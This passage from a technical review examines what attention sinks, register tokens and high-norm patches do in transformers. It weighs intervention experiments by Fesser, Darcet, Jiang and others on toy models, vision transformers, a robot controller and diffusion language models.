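where **v** is the sink's value vector and **r** is the total contribution of all the other positions. If the head does almost nothing, **v** has to be short:

1. The weights on the other positions add up to at most ε. If no value vector is longer than *V*, then **r** is no longer than ε*V*.
2. Doing almost nothing means that **o** has a length of at most some small δ.
3. Since *w***v** = **o** − **r**, the length of *w***v** is at most δ + ε*V*.
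4. Dividing by *w*, which is at least 1 − ε, gives

length of **v** ≤ (δ + ε*V*) / (1 − ε)

If the sink takes 95 per cent of the attention, ordinary value vectors are no longer than 5 and the output is exactly zero, the sink's value vector can be no longer than 0.25 / 0.95, or 0.26. The sink vector that cancelled the ordinary tokens in the earlier example, based on Guo and colleagues' theory, had this length. At 99 per cent the limit falls to 0.05. The more attention the sink takes, the shorter its value vector must be for the ordinary tokens to cancel it, and a sink that takes all the attention produces no update only if its value vector is exactly zero.

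The other diagnostic uses a matrix whose rows are the updates that a head sends to all positions in one input. Row *i* is *w*ᵢ**v** + **r**ᵢ, where **r**ᵢ is again no longer than ε*V*. Without the **r**ᵢ terms, every row would be a multiple of **v**, so the matrix would have rank one. For example, with **v** = (2, 2) and weights of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.99, the rows are (1.96, 1.96), (1.90, 1.90) and (1.98, 1.98). If **v** is long compared with ε*V*, the matrix has approximately rank one. If **v** is close to zero, the **r**ᵢ terms dominate, and the rows are all short but can point in many directions.

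Real matrices almost never have a rank of exactly one, so Fesser and colleagues use the stable rank, which is the total squared length of the rows divided by the part along the strongest direction. If 90 per cent of the total lies along that direction, the stable rank is 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1.

Low-rank updates don't necessarily make positions more alike. If three positions have the values 1, 4 and 7 in some channel and the update adds 5 to each, they become 6, 9 and 12, and the gaps between them stay the same. Fesser and colleagues prove the general version for a perfect sink. Broadcasting from a sink therefore needn't cause the over-mixing that Barbero and colleagues think sinks prevent.

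Both diagnostics use one input at a time. A long value vector and a rank of one show that a head sends its recipients nearly the same thing, but not whether what it sends changes with the input.

### A toy task that calls for a no-op

Fesser and colleagues trained a single attention head on sequences of 32 random vectors. At some positions, the layer had to return its input unchanged, so the head had to add nothing. At the others, the layer had to return zero, so the head had to add the negative of the input. Position 0 held a fixed token that didn't count towards the error, which gave the head a spare position to attend to.

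Positions that needed no update put an average of 99.29 per cent of their attention on position 0, and those that needed one put 1.22 per cent there. Position 0 would have received about 3 per cent if attention had been spread evenly. After the output matrix was applied, the value vector at position 0 had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary positions.

The researchers then changed either the value vector at position 0 or the attention it received. The last two columns give the typical size of the change in the output.

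| Intervention | Error | Where no update was needed | Where an update was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0 | 0 |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Use the sink's value from another example | 0.019 | 0 | 0 |
| Insert an ordinary value | 0.500 | 0.979 | 0.081 |
| Remove attention to the sink | 0.144 | 0.500 | 0.081 |

Inserting an ordinary value vector at position 0 is the most informative intervention. It leaves the attention unchanged but raises the error to 0.500, almost entirely because of the positions that attend to the sink. The attention on position 0 is therefore strong enough to produce a large update, and only the shortness of the original value vector prevents one. Swapping in the value vector from another example is uninformative here, because position 0 always holds the same token and so has the same value vector in every example.

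A head that does nothing at some positions and something at others also has to tell them apart. In a simplified construction, Fesser and colleagues write the sink's score as

score = λσγ / √d

Here λ measures how strongly the attending position has the feature that should trigger a no-op, σ measures how strongly the head's query and key matrices respond to that feature, and γ is the length of the sink's vector. Training can raise the score through either σ or γ. A large γ would be a massive activation, so massive activations can help raise the score but aren't necessary. This fits the models described earlier that have sinks but hardly any spikes. However, the construction leaves out normalisation, which stops γ from growing freely in real transformers.

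In a closely related version of the task, the trained head relied at least partly on σ. Its combined query and key matrix responded much more strongly to one direction than the same matrix did in a control model whose task never required a no-op. Sinks formed fastest when about half of the positions needed no update. They also formed when the task required a weaker update instead of none, so sinks can form without the need for an exact no-op.

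### A toy task that calls for a broadcast

In the second task, the source is whichever of the 32 positions has the vector that points furthest along a fixed direction. Every position must output its own input plus a rotated copy of the source's vector. The source differs between examples, so the model has to find it and then send its content to every position. Fesser and colleagues used two-layer models with one head per layer.

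In one trained model, only the first layer attends to the source. The source's value vector is about as long as the others, around 5.5, and the updates have a stable rank of about one, as the proof predicts. The researchers ran their interventions on another model, which had learned a different solution. Both of its layers attend to the source, with 92.9 per cent of the attention in layer 1 and 96.7 per cent in layer 2. Its attention maps would suggest that both layers broadcast the same content.

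Setting the source's value vector to zero can't establish what each layer sends, because it removes the constant and input-dependent parts of the vector together. Suppose a sink's value vector is (5, 1) for one input and (5, −1) for another, so that only the second entry depends on the input. Zeroing either one removes a vector of length about 5.1. If the value vector were (5, 0) for both inputs, zeroing would remove a vector of length 5, and the damage would probably be much the same.

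Swapping separates the two cases. Replacing (5, 1) with (5, −1) keeps the constant and changes only the part that depends on the input. It also gives a definite prediction that the output should move towards the answer the other input's content requires. He and Wu's transplant of a message between inputs, described earlier, relies on the same reasoning.

Fesser and colleagues replaced the source's value vector with the one from a second example, the donor, without changing the attention weights. The donor's target is the output that would be correct if every position kept its own input but added the donor's content.

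| Intervention | Layer 1: error on own target | Layer 1: error on donor's target | Layer 2: error on own target | Layer 2: error on donor's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 1.914 | 0.048 | 1.914 |
| Set the source's value to zero | 4.365 | 6.885 | 3.073 | 3.150 |
| Use the value from the donor's source | 0.102 | 1.868 | 1.949 | 0.230 |
| Use an ordinary value from the donor | 0.255 | 1.888 | 2.013 | 2.123 |

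At layer 2, the swap cut the error on the donor's target from 1.914 to 0.230, and over 99.99 per cent of the change in the output was common to all positions. Using an ordinary value from the donor instead changed the output by a similar amount but did not bring it closer to the donor's target. Layer 2 therefore sends the source's content, and the rest of the model uses it.

Zeroing did more damage at layer 1 than at layer 2, but swapping at layer 1 barely changed the output. From zeroing alone, one might have concluded that layer 1 was the main channel. The value vector at layer 1 apparently supplies something that later steps depend on but that varies little between sources.

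Even at layer 2, the source isn't a hub in the full sense. It sends its own content, so the task doesn't require it to gather any from other positions.

### Sinks in trained vision transformers

Fesser and colleagues next examined several pretrained vision transformers, including versions of DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. The main sink is the [CLS] token in the early layers and patches in deeper layers. Only certain heads have sinks. In the large version of DINOv2, some heads have a sink for nearly 80 per cent of images, while the heads next to them never have one.

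In the giant version of DINOv2, the sinks form two groups. One group, mostly in the early and middle layers, has value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual. The other, mostly in the deeper layers, has value vectors of ordinary length and updates with a rank close to one. The model therefore seems to contain both no-ops and broadcasts. A version of CLIP also has both groups.

The researchers checked this by intervening on sinks from each group and measuring how much the patch vectors changed in the last layer. For the no-op sinks, the results matched the toy task. Zeroing the value vector, or replacing it with a sink's value from another image, changed the patch vectors much less than inserting an ordinary value or removing the attention did.

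Zeroing the broadcast sinks' value vectors or removing the attention to them changed the patch vectors substantially, so these sinks do contribute. But replacing a sink's value with one from another image, or with the average of the head's sink values, had a much smaller effect than inserting an ordinary value. Most of what these sinks send therefore does not depend on the image.

The paper's abstract describes a broadcast sink as one that "aggregates and redistributes global information". Its layer 2 toy result fits the part about distributing information, but its interventions on trained models don't support the description. These sinks could have collected content from the whole image, because patches in a vision transformer can attend to all the others, whereas the causal mask stops the first token of a text from attending to later ones. However, the swaps did have a small effect, and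 the measurement covers patch vectors in general, so a small part that varies with the image could still matter for a particular task.

### Constant and content-carrying broadcasts

The broadcast sinks in these trained models come close to a constant broadcast, while layer 2 of the toy model produces a content-carrying one, whose update varies with the input. The interventions should affect no-ops and the two kinds of broadcast differently:

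| Intervention on the sink's value vector | No-op | Constant broadcast | Content-carrying broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set it to zero | Little change | Large change | Large change |
| Use the sink's value from another input | Little change | Little change | Output shifts towards the other input's content |
| Insert an ordinary value | Large change | Large change | Large change |

Only the middle row separates the two kinds of broadcast. All three interventions keep the attention weights fixed, so they don't test for information that a head conveys by attending to the same sink more at some positions than at others.

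In an older experiment, Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the massive activations in Llama 2 7B with their averages over other texts. This kept the constant part and removed the variation, much as a swap does. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on a wide range of language models. Substituting averages was harmless in almost every model. Zeroing the activations raised Llama 2 7B's perplexity on one set of texts from 5.13 to 8,977, but Falcon 2 11B's only from 4.91 to 5.28. The constant part therefore seems to matter a great deal in some models and very little in others.

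Replacing massive activations with their averages did no harm, but this is limited evidence in Owen and colleagues' tests because they placed a beginning-of-sequence marker before every text. The first position then has the same massive activations each time, so replacing them with their average can't change anything. Only replacements at later positions, such as those of delimiters, could have had an effect. Sun, Chen and colleagues ran their tests without the marker, so their first tokens did vary. The damage from zeroing is ambiguous in both studies because zeroing can also redirect attention.

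A similar problem affects *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, which tested Stable Diffusion 3. This model generates an image from a text prompt by removing noise in many steps, and nearly all its sinks are on prompt tokens. At every step, the researchers masked the position that received the most attention in each head of a middle layer. Across 553 prompts, the images matched their prompts as well as before, but the images themselves changed. In a smaller comparison that masked the same position in every head, masking the main sink changed the image more than six times as much as masking a random position.

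The paper suggests from this that sinks carry structured information about how the image develops. Masking can't establish that, because removing a useful constant could change the image just as much. The comparison with random positions is also uneven, because the strongest sink in that layer receives about 9.5 per cent of the attention in a typical head, whereas the average position in a sequence of more than 4,000 receives around 0.02 per cent. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* also finds that masking sinks does little harm to diffusion text generators, and doesn't settle what information some of the sinks store.

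### Giving broadcasts another route

If sinks perform two functions, a design that replaces one might leave the other in place. Fesser and colleagues tested this with a gate like the one Qiu and colleagues used, and a device they call a global pathway.

In each layer, the global pathway computes a weighted average of the vectors at all positions, transforms it, and adds the result back to every position, with a strength computed separately at each position. The average doesn't occupy a position in the sequence, so no position can attend to it and it can't become a sink. The pathway comes closer than the toy task's source to collecting content from many positions and distributing it to all of them, but the researchers had to build it into the model.

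Adding the pathway wasn't enough to make a model use it. In the toy broadcast task, the most-attended position in layer 2 still received 91 per cent of the attention. The researchers therefore added a penalty to the training loss, equal to the share of the attention update that all positions have in common. This cut the figure to 6 per cent with almost no change in the error. In a slightly simpler version, swapping in another example's global average at layer 2 reduced the error on that other example's target from 1.636 to 0.369, which shows that the content had moved to the new pathway.

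They then trained four large vision transformers for 50 passes through ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and counted the sinks in each. ImageNet accuracy measures how well a simple classifier can name the main object in a photograph from the model's vectors. The segmentation score measures how well a simple classifier can label the parts of scenes in the ADE20K dataset.

| Model | No-op sinks per image | Broadcast-like sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score |
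|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% | 0.212 |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% | 0.216 |
| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% | 0.181 |
| Gate, global pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% | 0.217 |

Gating eliminated the no-op sinks, as expected, but the number of broadcast-like sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. Adding the penalised pathway reduced it to 0.53. Fesser and colleagues conclude that a model that can suppress a head directly relies more on sinks for shared communication, and that the pathway, when added, carries most of that communication instead. The third model has the fewest broadcast-like sinks and the worst scores, so removing sinks doesn't in itself improve a model.

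The conclusion about communication is less certain than the counts. In these counts, a sink is broadcast-like if its value vector is at least half as long as the average for other positions, and a no-op if it is at most a fifth as long. But the gate acts after the value vectors are combined. A gated head could attend to a sink with a long value vector, close its gate and add almost nothing, and the sink would still count as broadcast-like. A gate also reduces the need for a sink's value vector to be short. Some of the 3.80 sinks may therefore be a new kind of no-op. The drop to 0.53 doesn't rule this out, because the penalty also applies to the attention update before the gate. Zeroing and swapping values in the gated model would help determine whether these sinks are no-ops.

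The choice of thresholds matters too. A position counts as a sink if at least 90 per cent of positions each give it half or more of their attention. When a sink receives exactly half of the attention and the output is zero, the earlier limit on its value vector becomes 0.5*V* / 0.5, or *V*, so a head could do nothing even if its sink had a value vector as long as any other. Fesser and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that requires at least half of the attention from every position. Under that rule, the baseline has only 0.02 no-op sinks per image, too few to show the gate's effect on them, but broadcast-like sinks still rise from 0.02 to 1.56.

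All four models have few sinks. The count covers 368 heads per image (23 layers of 16 heads), so even 3.80 sinks is about one head in a hundred. Each model comes from a single training run. The two models with the pathway also started with a different scaling of their layers. The researchers didn't train a baseline or a gated model with that scaling, so the pathway may not account for the whole difference.

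Registers move attention sinks without removing them, and they take over both the no-op and broadcast functions. In a giant DINOv2 model with four registers, these tokens receive nearly all the attention that would otherwise go to [CLS] and patch sinks. Most of the register sinks have very short value vectors, like no-ops. A smaller group has value vectors of ordinary length and updates with a rank close to one, like broadcasts.

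Registers can still improve the model. In a separate set of three training runs per design, adding registers raised the average segmentation score from 0.166 to 0.187 and left ImageNet accuracy at about 69.3 per cent. Combining registers with a gate on each channel raised the segmentation score to 0.200. Segmentation may improve because patches no longer have to serve as sinks and can represent their own part of the image.

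### Attention and function in a robot controller

Fesser and colleagues used toy models and image models, so the diagnostics are worth checking on a different task. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, studied π0.5, a model that takes camera images and an instruction and produces robot movements. Its input starts with a beginning-of-sequence token, followed by the image and instruction tokens. Another 50 tokens, called action tokens, represent successive steps of the movement, and the model refines them together.

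Earlier work called the first and last action tokens sinks because they attract extra attention. Zheng and colleagues found that they receive 5.4 per cent of the attention among action tokens, only slightly more than the 4 per cent that even attention would give them. The excess comes from the model's position encoding, and it largely disappeared when the researchers removed this encoding from the action tokens in the layers up to the one they measured. The two tokens have value vectors as long as those of other action tokens, and both contribute more than average to the attention output.

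To test whether these contributions matter, the researchers ran the controller on five simulated kitchen tasks, such as closing a fridge, with 250 attempts per condition. Masking both tokens raised the success rate by 3.2 percentage points and zeroing their value vectors raised it by 2.8, but neither was a clear change. Replacing the directions of their value vectors with those from another situation lowered the success rate by 3.6 points. The same replacement on the third and fourth action tokens lowered it by 28.4 points.

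So neither extra attention nor a large contribution identified the tokens that mattered most for success. Some of the difference may arise because the robot carries out only the first five steps before the model plans again, which means it performs the third and fourth steps but never the last one.

The beginning-of-sequence token looks much more like a typical sink. In 12 of the 18 layers, it receives more attention than all the image tokens together and more than all the instruction tokens together. In one layer it receives 78 per cent of the attention, and its value vector has length 0.73, compared with medians of 12.50 for image tokens and 6.19 for instruction tokens. By Fesser and colleagues' threshold, that would make it a no-op.

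The interventions suggest otherwise. Zheng and colleagues measured how far each one moved the planned actions from those of the unmodified model:

| Intervention on the beginning-of-sequence token | Median change in actions | Successes out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 107 |
| Set its value to zero | 0.238 | 140 |
| Remove attention to it | 0.036 | 116 |
| Use its value from another situation | 0.003 | 107 |

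If the sink is a no-op, zeroing its value should change almost nothing, and removing the attention to it should do more harm because that attention moves to other tokens. Here zeroing the value had by far the larger effect. Swapping in a value from another situation had almost no effect, as expected if the sink broadcasts a constant. This supports the main objection to the no-op account, that a short value vector can still make a difference. Value length is a useful first check, but it can't replace an intervention.

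The constant also seems to have made this controller worse. Zeroing it raised the success rate by 13.2 percentage points in one run and 6.0 in a second. Zheng and colleagues don't know why, and they don't claim that the gain would carry over to other models. They tested only one trained version of π0.5. Repeated runs of the same condition disagreed on 7 to 11 per cent of the attempts, although the researchers compared each intervention with a baseline from the same run.

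They also checked whether attention to this token keeps the 50 action tokens distinct, as the over-mixing theory might suggest. Removing that attention left the spread of the planned actions at 98.7 per cent of its normal value. Instead, the way the action tokens attended to one another kept the actions distinct. Making that attention uniform cut the spread to 2.4 per cent and, in a separate test on three of the tasks, cut successes from 58 to 6 out of 150.

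## What register tokens and high-norm image patches store

The idea of giving a transformer spare tokens goes back to 2020, when Burtsev and colleagues added "memory" tokens to a language model's input. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that this improved machine translation. Darcet and colleagues arrived at the same technique for images while looking for the cause of a fault in DINOv2.

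### Patches that lose their local content

LOST, a method that finds objects in photographs without labels, works well with the vectors of the original DINO model but poorly with those of DINOv2. Darcet and colleagues traced the problem to a few patches whose final vectors are about ten times as long as the rest. In the giant version of DINOv2, most patch vectors have lengths below 100, while 2.37 per cent exceed 150. These high-norm patch tokens begin to stand out around layer 15 of 40, and they appear only after a third of training. Of the six model sizes examined, only the three largest had them.

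High-norm patches usually occur in uniform background. Just after the model had turned pixels into vectors, the patches that would later become high-norm closely resembled their four neighbours. The model could therefore discard their contents without losing much information.

The researchers trained linear probes on single tokens to find out what these vectors contain. One probe predicted where in the image a token's patch came from, and another reconstructed the patch's pixels. Others classified the whole image from one randomly chosen token.

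| Probe | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, accuracy | 41.7% | 22.8% | |
| Pixels, error | 18.38 | 25.23 | |
| ImageNet, accuracy | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Aircraft types, accuracy | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Car models, accuracy | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

High-norm patches carry less local information and more information about the whole image than ordinary patches do. Their advantage in classification is small on ImageNet, where an ordinary patch also supports a fairly good classifier, and very large for aircraft and cars.

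Darcet and colleagues propose that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and use them to "store, process and retrieve" global information. They consider this harmful only because it overwrites patches, so they added register tokens for the models to use instead. Each register starts as a learned vector that is the same for every image, and the model discards it after the last layer.

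Training DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III with registers eliminated the high-norm patches in all three models. DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3 to 84.8 per cent and its segmentation score from 46.6 to 47.9, while the other two models changed little on these tests. Object discovery with LOST on one dataset improved from 35.3 to 55.4 per cent for DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 per cent for DeiT-III, but fell slightly for OpenCLIP. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, although ImageNet accuracy kept improving with more.

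The phrase "store, process and retrieve" covers claims that need different evidence:

1. Information about the image can be decoded from the token.
2. Other positions read that information.
3. The model's output depends on it.

The probes support only the first claim, since a probe can find information that the model never uses. The high-norm patches disappear when registers are added, which shows that registers can take over their role but not what that role is. The same thing could happen if the patches only absorbed attention harmlessly, and the registers in a trained DINOv2 include both no-op and broadcast-like sinks.

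### Moving the outliers

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found the components that create high-norm patches. In a base-sized OpenCLIP model, these outliers appear right after the feedforward part of layer 6. Fewer than ten neurons there, which they call register neurons, are consistently very active at outlier patches, much as a few units produce the massive activations in Llama 2 7B.

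They find these neurons by averaging each neuron's activation at outlier positions over many images and keeping those with the highest averages. To move an outlier, they copy each register neuron's highest activation in the image to a chosen patch and set the neuron to zero at all other positions. The chosen patch then becomes an outlier and receives attention from [CLS], while the original outliers disappear. They could also arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. Intervening on random neurons had little effect.

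Jiang and colleagues also moved the activations to an extra token instead of a patch. They appended this token to the input as a vector of zeros, which the model had never seen in training. This "test-time register" absorbed the outliers. In a large DINOv2 model, it raised the object-discovery score from 32.2 to 53.8 per cent, close to the 56.2 per cent of a model trained with registers.

A probe on the test-time register reached 84.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.3 per cent for a patch at the centre of the image and 85.6 per cent for [CLS]. This is better evidence that a token gathers information than a probe on a high-norm patch, because the register starts out identical for every image. Apart from the few copied activations, anything it holds about a particular image must have reached it through attention. It could still have copied most of this information from [CLS]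 rather than collecting it from many patches.

The same method confirms that becoming an outlier erases a patch's own content. CLIP models are vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which a misleading word written on an object makes the model misclassify it. These attacks succeeded 50.5 per cent of the time, but only 7.5 per cent when the researchers moved the outliers onto the patches containing the word. The rate was about the same when they blanked out the word in the image.

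### What holds in other models

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated the probes on a wider range of models, treating the longest 2 per cent of each model's patch vectors as outliers. Each cell below gives the result for ordinary patches, then for outliers.

| Model | Position accuracy | Pixel error | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
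| DINOv2 giant | 45.5% / 7.6% | 337 / 926 | 50.0% / 68.3% |
| DeiT3 medium | 7.5% / 7.1% | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2% / 79.0% |
| OpenCLIP base | 6.8% / 8.2% | 573 / 984 | 59.2% / 69.5% |
| DINOv2 small | 28.1% / 19.2% | 383 / 522 | 55.6% / 57.0% |
| Swin small | 19.4% / 13.4% | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1% / 76.2% |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8% / 100% | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3% / 63.5% |

The first three models are standard vision transformers with clear outliers. In all three, outliers are better for classifying the image and worse for reconstructing pixels. DINOv2 small serves as a comparison because it has no clear outliers, and its difference in classification nearly vanishes.

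The loss of position information is clear only in DINOv2 giant. In OpenCLIP base, the probe predicts the exact position more often for outliers than for other patches, but its predictions for outliers are farther off on average. The evidence from this model is therefore mixed, though Baxevanakis and colleagues count it as support for the original finding.

Model size doesn't determine whether outliers appear. OpenCLIP base and DeiT3 small have them, although both are well below the 300 million parameters that the original work suggested as a threshold. In DINOv2 large, some patches receive a great deal of attention from [CLS] even though their norms aren't unusually high.

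The pattern does not hold in Swin and PVT, which process images at several resolutions. In PVT-b2, outliers are worse for classification, but their position can be predicted from them perfectly. This could happen if the outliers always occur in the same place. Claims about what outliers store therefore apply to standard vision transformers, not to all image transformers.

Whether a patch becomes an outlier also depends on more than its own pixels. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) cropped each image twice, shifting the second crop by one patch. Most patches appeared in both crops with identical pixels but different positions and slightly different surroundings. The outliers often moved to other patches. In a large CLIP model, [CLS] attention to outliers moved by an average of 4.4 patch widths over the shared area, compared with 1.3 for attention to ordinary patches. This fits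 Jiang and colleagues' finding that the model can use almost any position for an outlier.

### Nearly identical vectors with different content

The probe results seem to conflict with the observation that high-norm tokens' vectors point in almost the same direction whatever the image is. According to Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, the 2024 paper *SINDER* by Wang, Zhang and Salzmann argued from this that the tokens don't depend on the image. Lappe and Giese found the same pattern in registers. In the second-to-last layer of DINOv2 giant, the register with the largest norm had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images.

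Two vectors can have a very high cosine similarity and still differ in a way that is easy to read out. Suppose a register's vector is (100, 1) for images of cats and (100, −1) for images of dogs. The dot product is 100 × 100 − 1 × 1, or 9,999, and each vector has a length of √10,001, so the cosine similarity is 9,999 / 10,001, or about 0.9998. But the second coordinate separates cats from dogs perfectly, and a probe or an attention head can use that coordinate alone.

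Normalisation before attention can make the difference easier to read. Dividing (100, 1) by its root mean square gives about (1.41, 0.014), which still points in the same direction. The model then multiplies each channel by its own learned factor. If the factors are 0.01 and 1, the two vectors become (0.014, 0.014) and (0.014, −0.014), and their cosine similarity falls to zero. (Layer normalisation also subtracts each vector's mean, which this two-channel example leaves out.)

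In DINOv2 giant, Lappe and Giese found that a few extreme channels dominate the register's vector and that layer normalisation greatly reduces them. The remaining differences need not be small in absolute terms. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.9989 differ by about 4.7 per cent of that length. The longest register's vector is roughly ten times as long as other tokens' vectors, so 4.7 per cent of its length is nearly half the length of an ordinary one.

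This shows that a register could hold image-dependent information despite the high similarity. The evidence that it does comes from the probes.

### Do other positions read it?

Lappe and Giese also tested whether [CLS] takes information from registers in the last layer. In the small and base versions of DINOv2, [CLS] attends mostly to patches, but in the large and giant versions it attends more to registers. Because attention alone doesn't show what a token contributes, they split the attention output at [CLS] into the parts that come from patches and from registers.

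One study compared the patch part and the register part of the attention output with the full output. It used centred kernel alignment, which measures whether images that are similar in one set of vectors are also similar in another. In the small and base models, the patch part matched the full output almost perfectly. In the giant model, the register part matched it better. A classifier trained on the full output also performed poorly in the two larger models when given only the patch part.

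The measure first subtracts the average over all images, which cancels any contribution that is the same for every image. The contribution [CLS] receives from registers in the giant model must therefore vary with the image. This is the most direct evidence for the second claim, that another position reads the information in a register, but it is not conclusive, because the attention weights also vary with the image. Even if the registers' value vectors were the same for every image, [CLS] could receive a different mixture of them each time, and the information would then come from [CLS]'s own query.

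Swapping a register's value vectors between images while holding the weights fixed would distinguish between these possibilities. In Fesser and colleagues' swaps, most of what sinks sent to patches in trained vision transformers didn't depend on the image. That doesn't establish what the summary token, [CLS], receives, because a register could have little image-specific effect on patches and still pass image-specific information to [CLS].

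The result also concerns only the attention output, which each layer adds to the vector [CLS] already has. Lappe and Giese left this existing vector out of the comparison, but they found that it dominates the final result in the giant model without registers. They suggest treating [CLS] as a kind of register too, because it can accumulate its own summary over many layers.

### Does the output depend on it?

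When Jiang and colleagues removed high-norm tokens altogether by setting the register neurons to zero at every position, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20 per cent. When they moved the activations to the extra token instead, accuracy stayed at 71.3 per cent. The model therefore needs a high-norm token, but it needn't be a patch. They also report that a bias in the attention calculation can replace this token, which suggests that at least part of what the model needs is a constant.

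In another experiment, they added a test-time register to the image encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a vision-language model, but didn't pass the register on to the language model. The language model therefore no longer received the outlier patches or anything in their place. The system's average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. Either the language model hadn't relied on what the outliers held, or it could get the same information from other patches.

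Varma, Rufail and colleagues compared the two kinds of token more directly in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (October 2026). They used sparse autoencoders, networks that express a vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. A vision-language model then described the image patches that activated each feature most. Features from register tokens tended to match objects and other high-level concepts, while features from high-norm patches tended to match background and texture.

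To test what the features do, they set five features to zero and measured how much the cosine similarity of the final patch vectors fell.

| Features removed | Five most active | Five least active |
|---|---|---|
| Register tokens | 48.17% | 47.05% |
| Outlier patches | 0.31% | 0.28% |
| All tokens, standard model | 0.65% | 0.30% |
| All tokens, model with registers | 7.86% | 7.39% |

Varma and colleagues conclude that register features are about 150 times more important than outlier features. The right-hand column undermines this, because removing the least active register features did almost as much damage as removing the most active ones. According to a caption in the paper, only six features are active at a time. If the five least active come from those six, they share at least four features with the five most active. If they include inactive features, setting those to zero changes nothing,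 so the damage must come from something else.

The autoencoder itself is a likely cause. Its reconstructions of register vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 with the originals, so replacing a register with its reconstruction could disrupt the model even if no features were removed. The outlier comparison is also questionable because the experiment used layer 8 of DINOv2 small, a model in which neither Darcet and colleagues nor Baxevanakis and colleagues found real outliers. The experiment instead counted the longest 2.37 per cent of patch vectors as outliers.

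In a further test, the researchers replaced whole registers with an average. Replacing one of the four changed the similarity by only about 0.01, but replacing a second lowered it by about 0.50. The researchers don't specify how they calculated the average. If they averaged the same register across many images, the drop would suggest that image-specific variation matters, but they think the registers perform a stabilising function that is much the same for every image. Their results support the claim that patch vectors depend on intact registers, but don't show that the vectors depend on what the registers hold about the image.

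In *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (July 2026), Hong, Wang and colleagues tried to make practical use of what registers store. Their method, RegToken, extracts a register-like vector from a vision transformer, converts it into a token, and inserts it into a separate generator that builds images from a short sequence of tokens.

| Inserted token | FID |
|---|---|
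| None | 21.2 |
| Random | 22.5 |
| From [CLS] | 20.5 |
| From a plain test-time register | 21.5 |
| From a trained register | 20.4 |
| RegToken, same image | 20.1 |
| RegToken, another image of the same class | 20.6 |
| RegToken, random image | 21.1 |

The last three rows in effect swap the token's source image. The token helps most when it comes from the same image and hardly at all when it comes from a random one, so the benefit seems to depend on image-specific content. However, the differences are small, and Hong and colleagues report a score of 20.1 for the standard RegToken configuration in their main results but 20.3 in their supplementary tables. A plain test-time register did slightly worse than no inserted token, although they claim that all the meaningful tokens helped. They also report that RegToken cuts the optimisation needed to reach a quality threshold from 74 steps to 52,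 but both figures exceed their stated limit of 50 steps.

Taken at face value, these results show that register content can be useful to a network outside the vision transformer, and they strengthen the case that this content can be decoded, but they don't show that the vision transformer's own positions use it.

Ro and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to divide CLIP's features into those that stay with the same patch when the crop shifts and those that move around. The second group is most active at outliers. Removing it from the final patch vectors slightly improved a probe's ImageNet accuracy in all three models they tested, for instance from 80.7 to 82.1 per cent in the one with the highest resolution. In that model, removing the first group and keeping the second gave 82.9 per cent. The outlier-linked features therefore contain plenty of information about the image's class, but the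 probe does just as well without them. The researchers removed the features after the last layer, so the experiment doesn't test whether earlier layers needed them.

### An added token with nothing in it

In language models, an extra token can improve performance without storing anything about the text. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, studied diffusion language models, in which sinks move around as the model refines its text. Wherever a sink appears, its value vector is short, with an average length of 2.36 in LLaDA, compared with 7.60 for ordinary tokens.

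They added a dedicated sink token at the start of the sequence and changed the attention mask so that every position could attend to it but it could attend only to itself. Like the first position in a causal language model, it couldn't gather information from other positions, but it could still broadcast a constant to them.

To rule that out as well, Zhang and colleagues trained another version with the token's value vector fixed at zero in every layer. The table shows accuracy for models with half a billion parameters.

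| Test | No added token | Added token | Added token with zero value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 44.7% | 55.5% | 55.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 27.1% | 32.2% | 32.9% |
| RACE | 31.3% | 33.8% | 32.9% |
| HellaSwag | 35.2% | 48.9% | 48.8% |
| PIQA | 55.3% | 63.4% | 64.1% |

The zero-value token performs about as well as the ordinary one, although it can only shrink a head's output. It has the same effect as replacing the 1 in Miller's formula with exp(s₀), where s₀ is the added token's score. Unlike the learned sink logit in gpt-oss, s₀ depends on the query, so the token can shrink a head's output more at some positions than at others.

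This strongly supports the no-op account in these models. Adding two or four tokens instead of one gave no consistent further gain, and the token worked about as well at the end as at the start. The benefit was smaller in models with 1.5 billion parameters, where HellaSwag accuracy rose from 59.5 to 61.3 per cent and scores on two of the eight tests fell slightly. However, Zhang and colleagues tested only a token that can't attend to the text. A token that could gather information from the text, as image registers can from patches, might bring a further benefit.

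## Do hub positions make a transformer one workspace?

Sinks, registers and [CLS] tokens differ in what they can take in and what they send out, so their results differ on the four tests for a hub. In the table below, "partial" means the evidence covers only part of the condition, and "untested" means none of the experiments described so far settles it.

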